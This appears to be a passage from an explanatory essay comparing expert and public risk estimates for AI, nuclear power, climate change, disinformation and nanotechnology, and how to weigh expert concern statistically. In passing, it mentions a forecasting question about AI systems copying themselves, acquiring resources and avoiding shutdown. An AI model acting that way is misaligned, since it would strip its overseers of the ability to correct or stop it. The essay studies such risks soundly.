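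Participants who were best at predicting other people's forecasts gave lower estimates of risk. Among AI experts, the top fifth at this task put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 3%, a quarter of the figure for all AI experts, though that group had only five people. Superforecasters did better than experts only at predicting what other superforecasters would say, which may just mean that they know one another well.

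Some participants thought the format was to blame. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* quotes Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most. He felt the organisers had spread the discussion too thinly over 59 questions. Many of his fellow superforecasters suspected that recent progress in AI was hype, like earlier waves of excitement, and he couldn't get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed. He also didn't notice anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning, though he met only some of the participants. If the rest lacked it too, the tournament's "AI experts" knew more about hazards than about building AI, and their estimates are weak evidence of what engineers think.

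### How the short-range forecasts turned out

In September 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute checked the forecasts for the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions whose answers were known by then, according to its *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* These questions covered bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and progress in AI. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall, and that both did much better than educated members of the public. Experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress in AI and overestimated progress in climate technology.

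Some of the AI forecasts had started to look cautious much earlier. In the Turing test, a machine must pass for a human in conversation. The median superforecaster expected an AI to pass a demanding version of the test by 2060, and the median expert expected this by 2045. A 2023 post on Astral Codex Ten described GPT-4 as already very close to passing.

The case for trusting superforecasters rests on their record of accurate short-range forecasts, but in this tournament neither they nor the experts did better than the other group. These results therefore remove one reason for preferring the superforecasters' lower estimates of AI risk, but they don't favour the experts' higher estimates either.

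The participants associated faster AI progress with greater danger, so any who underestimated the progress may also have underestimated the danger. After the tournament, the institute asked them to suppose that AI able to replace human workers at any task would arrive by 2070. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median estimate of extinction from AI by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' rose from 2% to 6%. If both groups now expect such AI sooner than they did in 2022, these answers suggest that they should also see more risk. On these figures, the superforecasters' estimate would still be well below the experts'.

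### Sceptics and worriers work together

The institute tried again in April and May 2023, with fewer people and only one hazard. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 11 people sceptical about AI risk and 11 concerned about it. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The concerned participants were all experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others in the effective altruism movement. The researchers chose participants because they disagreed, so the gap between the two groups does not measure how divided experts are in general.

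Over eight weeks, the typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the typical concerned participant spent 31. They read background material, talked on video calls and tried to identify events that would change their minds. The sceptics' median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates attributed the change to the attention that politicians and the public were paying to AI after the release of GPT-4.

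The two sides could summarise each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain why they failed to agree. Their different expectations for the next few years also explained very little of the disagreement. One of the best test questions Rosenberg and colleagues found was whether an independent evaluator would conclude by 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. They calculated that learning the answer would, on average, close only about 5% of the gap between the two sides. The sceptics thought there was about a 1% chance that an evaluator would conclude this, but said that it would raise their estimate of the risk from 0.1% to 1%.

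Both groups thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically important mental tasks by 2100. The concerned group put the chance of a very bad outcome from AI within the next thousand years at 40%, and the sceptics put it at 30%. These outcomes included extinction, the loss of half the population and a collapse in human well-being. Much of the dispute was therefore about timing. The concerned group's median date for AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450.

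The disagreement rested on different views of how the world works. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from what happened to other large mammals when humans arrived. Concerned participants were also more willing to trust a theoretical argument with many steps, whereas the sceptics wanted to see dangerous behaviour demonstrated. Such differences would influence a person's estimates for many hazards, which fits the correlations in the tournament. They would also make it hard for either side to learn the other's view just by studying AI for longer.

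The sceptics were worried too. One wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk", and another saw no reason for policy to differ between a 1% and a 25% chance of losing most of humanity.

### A larger study of nuclear war

Thirteen nuclear experts were too few to support firm conclusions, but Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) recruited 110, along with 41 superforecasters, for *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* They asked how likely nuclear weapons were to kill at least 10 million people by 2045, a hundred years after Hiroshima. According to a summary of the paper, the experts put the chance at 5%, half the public's figure and well above the superforecasters'. The experts considered a conflict between Russia and NATO the most dangerous, attributing 26% of the risk to it.

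As in the tournament, the public was the most worried about nuclear war, followed by the nuclear experts and then the superforecasters. Whether expertise goes with more or less concern therefore depends on which of the other two groups the experts are compared with.

The larger study also suggests that the tournament's nuclear experts were unusually pessimistic. They gave a 3.4% chance of a nuclear catastrophe killing more than 10% of humanity, about 800 million people, by 2050. The 110 experts in the larger study gave only a slightly higher chance, 5%, to a disaster killing 10 million. The two groups can't have had the same view of the danger unless most nuclear disasters that kill 10 million people would go on to kill hundreds of millions.

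### The expert panel of June 2026

The most recent evidence comes from the Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys a panel about AI in regular waves. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) covers the ninth wave, which ran from 19 May to 10 June. The institute asked AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public how likely it was that, by the end of 2050, AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. The median expert said 62%, the median superforecaster 70% and the median member of the public 35%.

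These are medians, so the first figure doesn't mean that 62% of experts expect such an event.

This is the clearest case so far of experts rating harm from AI as more probable than the public does. But the threshold for harm is low, since an AI error that brought down one airliner would meet it. Participants most often expected the harm to come from mistakes in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks. The superforecasters, who have no special knowledge of AI, gave a higher probability than the AI experts did, so experience of estimating probabilities may matter more here than understanding AI.

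The public's estimate was lower than the experts' for AI but twice as high for nuclear war. The public may worry too little about AI, or too much about nuclear war. Another possible explanation is that people who are unsure avoid numbers near 0% and 100%, whatever the hazard. They would then give higher estimates than experts for unlikely events, such as a nuclear war that kills 10 million people, and lower estimates for likely ones, such as a single deadly AI accident.

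The panel also estimated the chance of a global catastrophe, defined as in the tournament. The institute described two possible futures. In one, AI progress is slow and AI remains a capable assistant. In the other, progress is rapid and AI can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks by 2030. The table shows the experts' median probability of an AI-related catastrophe in each future.

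| By the end of | If AI progress is slow | If AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The median expert put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15% if AI advances rapidly. The Forecasting Research Institute divided each expert's estimate for AI by the same person's estimate for all causes. The median share was 67% if AI advances rapidly and about 30% if it advances slowly. The other hazards seem to contribute roughly five percentage points in both scenarios, so AI's share is larger in the rapid scenario because experts expect AI to be more dangerous.

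The two-thirds figure describes what experts would expect if rapid progress happened, not how likely they think rapid progress is, so a headline that leaves out this condition will mislead people. Someone who accepted the medians in the table and gave rapid progress a 30% chance and slow progress a 70% chance would put the overall probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 4.4%, compared with 10% for someone certain of rapid progress.

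Even 10% is below the 12% that the tournament's AI experts gave in 2022 without assuming rapid progress. AI then advanced faster than those experts had expected, which could have led to a higher figure in 2026. The most likely explanation is that the two groups were made up of different kinds of people. Many of the tournament's experts came from organisations that work on existential risk, and changing who counts as an AI expert can easily move a median more than four years of AI progress does.

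## Why concern rises with expertise in some fields and falls in others

Specialists worry less than the public about nuclear power and more about climate change. On disinformation and AI, whether they worry more or less depends on the question and on which specialists answer it. At least six explanations could account for this pattern, and several could be true at once.

### Correcting a public error

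Specialists may know things that the public doesn't. Learning more should calm people who overestimate what a reactor accident would do, and alarm people who underestimate how strong the evidence on global warming is. Whether expertise raises or lowers concern would then depend on which mistake the public had made.

This explanation is a little too easy to apply to any hazard, since one can always say that the public was wrong. It needs evidence beyond the experts' own opinions. Temperature measurements provide that evidence for climate change. For disinformation, records of what people read provide it on one question, the amount of false news people read, which is far lower than Americans estimate.

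Accidents since the 1970s provide a partial check on people's estimates of the risk from nuclear power. Chernobyl killed about 30 plant workers and firefighters within a few months, and in 2005 a group led by United Nations agencies estimated that radiation would eventually kill up to 4,000 of the most exposed people. Some estimates for all of Europe are several times higher. The people in Slovic's study who expected 100,000 or more deaths in a disastrous year were probably too pessimistic, but those who expected 10,000 weren't clearly wrong.

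So far, events have tested only beliefs about what AI can do. Both the experts and the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament underestimated its progress. People who expected faster progress were closer to the truth, but being right about progress can't establish who is right about extinction.

If knowledge causes these gaps, laypeople who learn more should move towards the specialists' view, but they hardly do. In Colorado and New Mexico, people who answered more radiation questions correctly were only slightly calmer about nuclear waste. In Kahan's study, scientific literacy made almost no difference to average concern about the climate. In Physics Today's *Questions and answers with Harry Collins* (2015), the sociologist says that teaching people more science won't make them agree about global warming, since scientists know far more than the public and still don't always agree.

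Collins also argues that the crucial part of expertise is tacit knowledge, which people acquire by belonging to a community of experts and can't get from reading alone. It includes knowing which published work to take seriously. A quiz about electrons or radiation doesn't measure tacit knowledge, so the weak results from quizzes count against the idea that school science changes people's concern, but not against the idea that years in a field do.

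### Choosing a field because of a belief

A student who thinks reactors are dangerous is unlikely to train as a nuclear engineer, while one who fears AI may well go into AI safety. This selection can produce calm specialists in one field and alarmed specialists in another, even if their training taught them nothing about the risks.

Selection is clearest in AI safety, as the guest list of the Summit on Existential Security illustrates. Disinformation research also seems to select people by their politics, given how many of the academics in Altay's survey were left of centre. But this doesn't easily explain why psychologists and political scientists in that survey disagreed so much about the 2016 election, unless their politics also differed greatly.

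Selection is a poor explanation for climate scientists' agreement that humans are causing the warming. If they agreed only because environmentalists had filled the field, meteorologists and other Earth scientists should have remained unconvinced, but most of them came to agree over the following decade. Selection could still affect how distressed climate scientists feel about the warming. It is also a poor explanation for the views of Slovic's 15 experts on nuclear power, because few if any of them had chosen to work on reactors.

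AI researchers' worries vary with their beliefs about where AI is heading. In the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, 10% of the researchers who did not think artificial general intelligence was inevitable named hype as their greatest worry, compared with 2% of those who did. Privacy was the greatest worry for 5% of those who thought it was inevitable and 2% of those who did not, which is harder to explain. Everyone surveyed was already an AI researcher, so the survey can't show whether they brought their beliefs into the field or formed them there.

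### Jobs, funding and status

People may also adjust their opinions to suit their employers, funders and colleagues. A nuclear company has reason to prefer engineers who think its plants are safe, and a charity that funds work on AI risk has reason to prefer researchers who are worried about it. This can happen without anyone lying, because someone who spends every day among colleagues who think a plant is safe will hear the arguments for its safety more often than the arguments against it.

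Scientists' views of nuclear power's risks varied with their employers, which gives some support to the idea that careers influence experts' concern. But the experts Slovic studied were calm about nuclear power even though they didn't have careers in it.

Incentives don't explain expert concern about climate change well, because even Exxon's scientists made much the same projections as academics did. Disinformation researchers have a reason to call the problem serious, because few funders will pay for research on a trivial one. But they can also gain status by taking a more reassuring view, since Budak and colleagues published theirs in Nature.

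The best test of whether jobs affect concern about AI is to compare researchers in companies with those in universities. Company researchers trust AI companies more and are more likely to say that the public worries too much, as one would expect if their jobs encouraged them to reassure people. But in the London survey they were no less likely to rank existential risk first, and in the 2023 survey of conference authors they gave the same median probability of disaster as academics.

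O'Donovan and colleagues found other differences, which don't all support the same explanation. About 2% of researchers at universities and research organisations worried most about AI's effect on the environment, while the figure for those at firms rounds to zero. This could be a sign that employees overlook a harm their employers cause. However, 7% of researchers at firms worried most about hype, which their employers have been accused of spreading, compared with 4% of the others. Researchers at firms also mentioned jobs slightly more often (9% against 7%), though a difference that small could easily be due to chance.

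About the same share of researchers in each sector agreed that most people do not understand AI's potential risks and that computer scientists are best placed to understand them. That belief raises the standing of the whole profession, so comparing researchers by employer can't detect a bias they all share.

### Building a technology and studying its harms

Climate scientists look alarmed and nuclear engineers look calm, possibly because the engineers build the hazard they study and the climate scientists do not. Most AI researchers are also builders. Builders spend their days making a technology work and see it fail in ways they can fix, while people who study its harms start from the damage it does.

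The proper way to test whether builders worry less than people who study harm is to compare the two groups within a single field. On nuclear power, life scientists saw more risk than physicists and engineers. On climate change, economic geologists, who help to find the fuels, were half as likely as active climate researchers to accept that humans were a significant cause of the warming. Both results fit the pattern, but the experts in *Rating the Risks* do not, because they assessed risks for a living and still thought nuclear power fairly safe.

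In disinformation, the builders are propagandists and, arguably, the platforms that spread their work. None of the surveys covered either group, so the explanation is untested for disinformation. It also doesn't account for disagreements among disinformation researchers, since they all study the harm.

Among AI researchers, safety specialists are much more worried than other academics or people in industry. Most of the others appear to think about harm as builders do, attributing it to the people who use AI. In the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, nearly a quarter of the answers about the greatest worry mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use, while smaller numbers of researchers worried about the technology itself or the companies behind it. They see signs of a "division of moral labour", in which scientists are responsible for research and society for how people use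 it, though two thirds of the researchers also said that creators should answer for what their systems do.

The lab employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* build the systems they warned about. They may be unrepresentative of their colleagues, but they show that building a technology doesn't prevent people from fearing it. Some of the most prominent critics of the atomic bomb were physicists who had helped build it.

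### Distance from the work

The sociologist Donald MacKenzie introduced the certainty trough in *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), a history of nuclear missile guidance systems. He asked how anyone could be sure that a missile would land where its designers said it would. The United States tested its long-range missiles by firing them from California across the Pacific, but in a war they would have flown over the Arctic. Guidance engineers knew the gaps in the evidence. People who were committed to the missiles but did not produce the accuracy figures tended to accept them as facts. Outsiders often doubted the figures too, including supporters of bomber aircraft, a rival weapon.

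*The Certainty Trough* (MacKenzie, 1998) describes how uncertainty about a technology varies with distance from the work. Uncertainty is high among the people closest to the work, dips among committed users (the trough), and rises again among people who distrust the institution or prefer another technology. The paper contrasts this pattern with the common expectation that those closest to a technology have the most confidence in it and that ignorant people fear it.

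Collins makes a related claim, that "distance lends enchantment". *The Third Wave of Science Studies* (Collins and Evans, 2002) represents a scientific controversy as a target, with a "core-set" at the bull's-eye, perhaps a dozen scientists whose experiments or theories bear directly on the question. Other scientists are in the next ring, and the public is in the outermost one. Core scientists are slow to become certain because they constantly hear their rivals' counter-arguments.

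Scientists just outside the core-set usually become certain first, partly because they learn about the work from colleagues, journals and the news, all of which simplify it. People outside the core-set also use science to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to fund research on cold fusion, and small doubts are of little use to them. Once they have acted, the remaining doubts become harder to defend.

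MacKenzie and Collins agree that people close to the work are less certain than people one step away, but they differ about people further away. MacKenzie describes these outsiders as doubting the technology, while Collins thinks distance makes scientific work look "more decisively perfect—or wrong".

Both ideas are about certainty, which isn't the same as worry. A person can be sure that AI is harmless or sure that it will kill everyone. If outsiders were split evenly between these views, their average estimate of the risk would be 50%. Insiders who had no idea either way would have the same average, so a survey that reports only averages wouldn't distinguish the two groups.

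O'Donovan and colleagues apply both ideas to AI. They cite MacKenzie as a reason to be sceptical of risk assessments by people with a political or financial stake. They also conclude that their survey supports "distance lends enchantment", because the researchers closest to the technology were more uncertain.

Their survey provides little evidence for this conclusion. They asked researchers what worried them most, but not how sure they were. A thousand people who were each certain of a different danger would give just as wide a range of answers. They also surveyed only AI researchers, and the British surveys used for comparison didn't measure certainty about AI's risks either. On the question about training data, 5% of researchers and 25% of the public said they didn't know. That question was about policy, not risk, but the researchers had firmer opinions on it.

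It is also unclear who is closest to AI. If the core-set consists of engineers at frontier labs, most of the researchers in the London survey were just outside it, so they would fall in the trough and be overconfident. If the core-set includes anyone who publishes on AI, the overconfident people would be executives, investors and commentators. The theory could therefore be used to dismiss either the calm academics or the alarmed executives.

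Collins and Evans also say that when the public sees a scientific dispute before the core-set has reached agreement, people who expect scientists to present a united front see them arguing and changing their minds, and lose confidence in them. The public argument between Hinton and LeCun fits this description well. Their argument could make some people more worried about AI and others more dismissive.

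The evidence from climate science is mixed. Schmidt (2008), a climate modeller, complained that the media treat model output as exact predictions and that some people blindly dismiss anything involving modelling. Modellers share an understanding of what their models can and can't do, but rarely write it down. This is close to what Collins describes. But in 2009 Earth scientists outside climate research were less likely than climate researchers to accept that humans were causing the warming. If distance always produced certainty, they should have been at least as convinced.

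The anthropologist Myanna Lahsen challenged the trough in *Seductive Simulations?* (2005), for which she interviewed and observed climate modellers and atmospheric scientists. She found it hard to separate the producers of climate models from the users, because many groups contribute to a model. She also found that modellers were sometimes worse than some users at identifying a model's shortcomings. Similarly, official reviewers of the Reactor Safety Study found that it had understated its own margins of error.

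The surveys of nuclear power do not separate reactor designers from the managers who run reactors, so they can't show a trough. Among disinformation specialists, fact checkers were less likely than journalists to think AI will make people stop believing anything they see. This fits Collins's idea if fact checkers are closer to the problem, but there were only 16 journalists.

### Risks that are hard to analyse

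Ben Garfinkel, writing on the Effective Altruism Forum, offers an explanation based on the hazards rather than the experts. He observes that people who work on existential risk worry most about the dangers that are hardest to analyse. His example is *The Precipice* (2020), in which the philosopher Toby Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at about one in ten from AI and one in a thousand from climate change. Ord calls AI "the most speculative case for a major risk in this book".

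Garfinkel's argument starts with someone hearing about a possible threat to humanity for the first time. That person might reasonably give it something like a 10% chance of leading to disaster by default. If research could then make the matter much clearer, the person would have about a 90% chance of becoming less worried. If it couldn't, the person would stay at about 10%.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are 20 such dangers and research can completely settle ten of them. On average, nine of those ten will turn out to be harmless and one will be real. People will then worry about the one proven danger and the ten that nobody understands, although at the start there was no reason to think either group of ten was more dangerous.

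This is no reason to lower estimates for the ten unsettled dangers. Research on any one of them would probably be reassuring, but there is a 10% chance that it would confirm the worst, so the expected estimate after research is still 10%. Garfinkel accepts this. He thinks a person can coherently believe that clearer thinking would probably show AI to be no great danger, and still worry about AI more than about anything else, because nobody can yet think about it clearly enough to rule the danger out.

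Researchers have much stronger evidence about climate change than about misaligned AI. Garfinkel points out that climate researchers have reasonably valid models, evidence from past changes in global temperature, and knowledge of how people and other species live in different climates. Researchers studying misaligned AI have had to rely on loose analogies, abstract arguments, guesses about what future developers will want, and a single case of intelligence evolving. They can also observe existing AI systems, but Garfinkel's example was AI that plays video games, which he thought would probably differ greatly from future systems.

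One reply to Garfinkel quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who objects that any risk analysis may itself be wrong. Holdren made the same objection about reactor safety. This possibility limits how far research can reduce worry, even about a hazard that looks easy to analyse.

Garfinkel adds that when evidence is weak, people's starting points matter a lot. Some people who fear AI ask how the world would look different if AI were not going to kill everyone. They seem to assume that the danger is likely until someone disproves it. Others, including Garfinkel, start from a low probability and want arguments for raising it. This would explain why the sceptical and concerned participants in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* barely changed their views over eight weeks together.

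The argument is about people who work on existential risk, but one can extend it to the gap between specialists and the public. Specialists have access to the research, while most of the public has only something like a first reaction. If research can settle a question, specialists should agree with one another and differ from the public, usually by being calmer; otherwise, they should disagree among themselves.

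This argument fits nuclear power, where most specialists are calm. It also fits disinformation, where researchers who have measured exposure find less than the public imagines but still disagree about long-term harm, which is much harder to measure. Research confirmed that the danger from climate change was real, although few people who study existential risk expect it to cause extinction. AI specialists disagree widely, as one would expect when a hazard is hard to analyse. But the argument doesn't explain why AI safety researchers are more worried than other AI researchers, since the risk is equally hard for both groups to analyse.

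### A check from nanotechnology

Nanotechnology, which manipulates matter at about the scale of molecules, can test these explanations because specialists were split in an unusual way. Scheufele, Corley and colleagues (2007), in *Scientists worry about some risks more than the public*, asked American scientists and the American public identically worded questions in mid-2007. They interviewed 1,015 adults by telephone (a response rate of about 31%) and surveyed scientists and engineers by post, receiving 363 replies (about 40%).

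Scheufele and colleagues searched more than 90,000 nanotechnology publications and selected roughly 1,000 lead or contact authors in the United States whose work in the field had been cited by others at least five times. This definition of an expert is much stricter than the one in Brauner's study of AI.

The scientists were more optimistic than the public about benefits such as better treatments for disease and a cleaner environment. The public was more concerned about five of the survey's seven risks: loss of privacy, use by terrorists, an arms race, loss of jobs and self-replicating robots. The robots worried people least, troubling about one in ten members of the public and one in twenty researchers, according to NSF, the American science agency that helped fund the study.

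The scientists were more concerned than the public about the other two risks, pollution and new health problems. According to University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Nanotech's health, environment impacts worry scientists*, more than 30% of the scientists and 20% of the public were concerned about health, while 20% of the scientists and 15% of the public were concerned about pollution. With samples of this size, both gaps are too large to be chance, though the pollution gap only just. Each concern was still a minority view among the scientists.

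*Risks and nanotechnology* (Siegrist, Wiek and colleagues, 2007), published the same year, reported that the Swiss public was more concerned than experts and industry. It surveyed 375 laypeople and a convenience sample of 46 experts. This result contradicts the previous study less than the two titles suggest, because the American public was also more concerned than scientists about most of the risks.

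Nanotechnology scientists were more worried than the public about how the technology might affect people's health, even though they had built careers on it and public alarm could have hurt their funding. This is evidence against the idea that people who build a technology always play down its harms. Wanting grants for safety research could explain their worry about health, but not why they were less worried than the public about the other five risks, some of which also need research.

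The result fits the idea that specialists correct a public error, or at least fill a gap in public knowledge. Scientists and policymakers had been discussing the lack of safety research on nanotechnology for some time, while the news media paid little attention. In November 2006, for example, an environmental group asked the American government to regulate products containing silver nanoparticles as pesticides. The public hardly noticed this request, or that Amazon and another retailer responded by deleting the word "nanotechnology" from descriptions of such products, including food containers.

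The scientists' concern also fits Garfinkel's argument. They worried most where they had the least evidence. Scheufele said that they were telling people, "we don't know. The research hasn't been done," rather than reporting known problems.

The nanotechnology scientists were more concerned than the public about direct physical effects and less concerned about jobs and privacy. Similarly, Pew's AI experts were slightly more concerned than the public about inaccurate information from AI and much less concerned about jobs. In both cases, specialists were most concerned, relative to the public, about faults in the technology itself. They may know more about these faults, or may think about them more often than about how the technology affects other people's lives.

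### Explanations that predict the same result

A survey that finds nuclear engineers less worried than the public can't show why. The engineers may have learned that reactors are safe, entered the profession because they already thought so, adopted their employers' opinions, or spent too little time studying accidents. Any of these would explain the gap. The same four factors would make AI safety researchers worry more than other AI researchers, because safety researchers know more about the dangers, chose the field out of concern, often depend on worried funders, and study harm for a living.

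Comparing researchers at different employers doesn't separate the effects of incentives and selection. If AI researchers at companies trust companies more than academics do, their jobs may have changed their minds, or people who distrusted companies may have stayed at universities. Distinguishing these explanations would require surveying the same researchers before and after they changed jobs. Separating the effects of selection and knowledge would similarly require following students from before they chose a field until they had worked in it for some years.

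The explanation based on distance makes a more distinctive prediction: uncertainty should either fall, or fall and then rise, as people get further from the work. Testing this requires surveying at least three groups at different distances and asking how sure they are, a question surveys rarely include. The explanation based on difficulty of analysis predicts differences between hazards and changes over time as the evidence improves, so a single survey about one hazard can't test it. Specialists may disagree widely because the risk is hard to analyse or because people with opposite beliefs have joined different parts of the field.

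| Explanation | Nuclear power | Climate change | Disinformation | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge corrects a public error | Partly fits | Fits on the cause of warming | Fits on exposure, unclear on harm | Fits on capabilities, untested on extinction |
| People choose a field because of their beliefs | Possible for engineers, not for Slovic's experts | Poor fit on the cause of warming | Possible | Fits safety researchers |
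| Jobs, funding and status | Fits differences between employers | Poor fit | Mixed | Mixed |
| Builders differ from those who study harm | Mostly fits | Fits | Untested | Fits safety researchers, not worried lab staff |
| Distance from the work | Untested | Mixed | Weak support | Untested |
| The risk is hard to analyse | Fits | Fits on extinction | Fits | Fits the wide disagreement |

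## How to weigh a report of expert concern

A specialist's alarm should change a reader's estimate of a danger only if the specialist would probably be calmer if the danger were small. Selection, incentives and habits of thought can make specialists alarmed or calm regardless of how large the danger is, so they affect how much weight a report of concern deserves.

### One alarmed specialist

Bayes' rule gives the size of the change. It is easiest to use with odds, which compare the chance that a claim is true with the chance that it is false. A 1% chance is odds of 1 to 99. The rule says:

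new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if the hazard is grave ÷ chance of the evidence if it is not)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60% of specialists would be alarmed if a hazard were grave, and 40% would be alarmed even if it were not. A reader who thinks there is a 1% chance that the hazard is grave picks a specialist at random and finds that she is alarmed. Her alarm is 1.5 times as likely if the hazard is grave (60 divided by 40), so the odds that it is grave rise from 1:99 to 1.5:99, and the reader's estimate rises from 1% to about 1.5%.

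If only 10% of specialists would be alarmed about a small danger, the odds rise sixfold and the estimate rises to about 5.7%. The specialist's opinion is the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the share of specialists who would be alarmed if the danger were small. Readers need to know that share most, but no survey can measure it directly.

Expert concern is much stronger evidence in some fields than in others. If carbon dioxide barely warmed the planet, decades of temperature records would have shown it by now, and few climate scientists would still be predicting 2.7 °C of warming. Their forecasts are therefore strong evidence. AI safety attracts people who are already worried, so perhaps 95% of its researchers would be alarmed if AI were very dangerous and 90% if it weren't. On those numbers, hearing from one alarmed safety researcher would raise a 1% estimate that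 AI is very dangerous to only about 1.05%. Hearing from a calm one would roughly halve the 1% estimate.

An opinion is more informative when it goes against the interests of the person giving it. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, cites a study of published reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of reports sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. The companies may have been testing better drugs, but if bias explains much of the gap, a favourable company report deserves little weight, far less than an unfavourable one.

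The false-alarm rate for ordinary AI researchers is hard to guess. Many may write 5% for anything they consider unlikely, and would have given the same answer about a harmless technology. But most earn their living from AI, which gives them a reason to think well of it. A reader could defend either of the multipliers above, 1.5 or 6.

### A hundred alarmed specialists

Applying the rule once for each survey respondent soon gives absurd results. With the 60% and 40% figures, the reader multiplies the odds by 1.5 for each alarmed specialist and divides them by 1.5 for each calm one. If 60 out of 100 are alarmed, the 40 calm ones cancel out 40 of them, and the other 20 multiply the odds by about 3,300, raising the reader's probability from 1% to 97%.

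This calculation assumes that the specialists made their mistakes independently. Suppose instead that they trained at five schools, 20 at each, and that everyone from the same school holds the same view. If the specialists from three schools are alarmed and those from the other two are calm, there are still 60 alarmed specialists and 40 calm ones. But the reader has heard only five independent opinions, so the estimate should go back to 1.5%.

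Real fields lie between these extremes. If every pair of people has the same correlation, *r*, between their errors, then *n* people are worth *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.1, a hundred specialists are worth about nine independent ones, and a thousand are worth slightly less than ten. A larger survey therefore measures the field's opinion more precisely but does very little to correct a mistake that the field shares.

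The philosopher Goldman shows that a second expert's agreement adds evidence for a claim only if that expert is more likely to agree when the claim is true than when it is false. Suppose that expert X believes a claim and expert Y agrees. Their combined multiplier is X's own multiplier, times the chance that Y would agree with X if the claim were true, divided by the chance that Y would agree with X if it were false. If Y always follows X, as a devotee follows a guru, both chances are 100% and Y adds nothing. Y also adds nothing if both chances are 80%, or if both are 40%. Goldman uses the term "non-discriminating reflector" for someone whose agreement doesn't depend on whether the claim is true.

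A second expert's agreement adds evidence if that expert would sometimes have caught the first expert's mistake, either by running a separate experiment or by looking for flaws in the first expert's reasoning. It can add evidence even when both experts rely on the same source. Alves and Posselt, in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas* ("Disagreement and deference to experts"), give the example of two specialists who separately read the same new book and accept its conclusion. Each has used their own expertise to judge the book, so their agreement is stronger evidence than one specialist's opinion.

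*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (November 2026) reports how 241 models from 33 developers answered the extinction question from the 2023 survey of AI researchers. This is an extreme case of shared sources. The models learned from much of the same public text, which includes many people's opinions about AI risk, so their answers are much weaker evidence than 241 independent opinions would be.

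In *When experts disagree* (2006), the philosopher David Coady disputes Goldman's principle and defends, with qualifications, judging a view by how many experts hold it. Alexandra (2014), reviewing Coady's later book *What to Believe Now*, explains the argument using climate science. Even if most climate scientists had simply accepted the conclusions of a few colleagues, they would still have chosen those colleagues over the dissenters. Climate scientists are good at telling who in their field is knowledgeable, an ability Coady calls "meta-expertise". Alexandra finds the argument persuasive.

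Coady is probably right about climate scientists, but this isn't a serious problem for Goldman's formula. The formula gives some weight to a scientist who is better at choosing whom to follow, because that scientist is more likely to agree with X when X is right. How much weight depends on how well people in the field can recognise a good judge. Climate scientists can check whether a colleague's past projections came true, while AI researchers can see who builds good models, which is a poor guide to who is right about extinction.

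The opinions of careful thinkers can also count as only one if they all use the same method. In *Belief Dependence*, Barnett imagines millions of people who tell a chicken's sex from its strut, and one person who tells it from its head movements. Both methods are right 90% of the time, and nobody misapplies them. If the millions say a chicken is male and the one person says it is female, an onlooker should consider both sexes equally likely. Once one of the millions has spoken, the onlooker can predict what the rest will say, so their agreement adds no further evidence.

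If a hundred AI researchers are worried because of the instrumental convergence argument, their number is evidence that the argument persuades competent people, but it isn't a hundred separate pieces of evidence about AI. The same is true of a hundred sceptics who all reason that earlier excitement about AI came to little.

### The people who did not answer

The calculations so far have assumed that the reader knows what share of the field is alarmed. A survey shows this only for the people who answered. Suppose 15% of those invited respond, and half of them give a catastrophe at least a 5% chance. They make up 7.5% of everyone invited, so the true share could be anywhere from 7.5%, if none of the other 85% would have given such an answer, to 92.5%, if all of them would have.

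*Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error* (Dominitz and Manski, 2024) shows that if a pollster assumes nothing about the people who didn't respond, the range of possible results is exactly as wide as their share of the people invited, however many that is. Its example is a New York Times poll from the summer of 2024 with a response rate of about 1.4%. With undecided voters excluded, the conventional result for Donald Trump was 54.4%, plus or minus 2.5 points. Without any assumption about nonrespondents, it becomes 50.1%, plus or minus 49.3 points.

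Hardly anyone believes the truth lies at either end of such a range. According to *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), the statistician William Cochran used worst-case limits for surveys in 1953 but gave them up because they were often too wide to be useful. Analysts can narrow the limits by making assumptions, and *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) recommends reporting how much each assumption contributes. The table does this for the invented survey, and each row is independent of the others.

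| Assumption about the people who did not answer | Share of everyone invited who would give at least 5% |
|---|---|
| None | 7.5% to 92.5% |
| 40% of everyone invited never saw the invitation, for reasons unrelated to their views | 12.5% to 87.5% |
| Between 30% and 70% of them would give at least 5% | 33% to 67% |
| Their share is within 10 points of the respondents' share | 41.5% to 58.5% |
| They have the same views as the respondents | 50% |

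The second row follows *Using Missing Types to Improve Partial Identification* (2016), a study of HIV in Malawi, where some people's results were missing only because they had moved away. It is easy to believe that some answers are missing for such a reason, but assuming so narrows the range little here. The assumptions that narrow it a lot are about the opinions of people who didn't answer, so they need some support.

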